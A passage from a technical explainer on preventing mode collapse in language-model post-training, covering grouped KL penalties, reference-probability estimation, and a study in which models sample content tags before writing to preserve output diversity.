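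The right groups also depend on the prompt and the purpose. If the groups are too broad, a policy can lose variety within them without any penalty from the β_c term. For example, a penalty that groups stories by setting would not prevent every story from having the same plot. If each group contains only one string, the β_c term becomes the ordinary KL penalty.

Each group also needs a reference probability, which is hard to estimate for rare groups. A kind of story with a probability of 2 percent has a 72 percent chance of being absent from 16 samples. If its reference probability is therefore estimated as zero, any later story of that kind makes the reverse KL infinite. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes an alternative that adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled responses in each group. With long responses, one sample can easily be e^50 times as probable as another, so its group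 would receive almost all the weight.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, avoid estimating these probabilities by making the model describe its content first. They trained models on documents with added tags for features such as topic and location. During supervised fine-tuning, they excluded the tags from the loss, so the model learned to write a response for given tags but not which tags to choose. When it answers a prompt, the model samples tags and then writes a response that matches them.

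One test used stories beginning "Once upon a time", with a judge labeling eight features such as genre and location. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy of the labels was 8.56 in the base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method. The two fine-tuned models had almost the same accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests, at 62.4 and 62.3 percent. When the new model skipped the tags, its entropy fell to 7.01, so most of the gain depended on choosing the content before writing.

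In another experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics. The variety of topics in the models' output rose with the variety in the data after ordinary fine-tuning, but much less so with the new method. This is good evidence that training can change how a model writes without changing its mix of content as much.

However, these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In reward training, the reward would depend on the tags as well as the wording, so updates would favor tags that led to high-scoring responses. Excluding the tags from the loss would remove the direct pressure on them, but changes to shared parameters could still shift the mix of tags. The method also takes its reference probabilities from pretraining, so it would preserve any imbalance in the base model's content.
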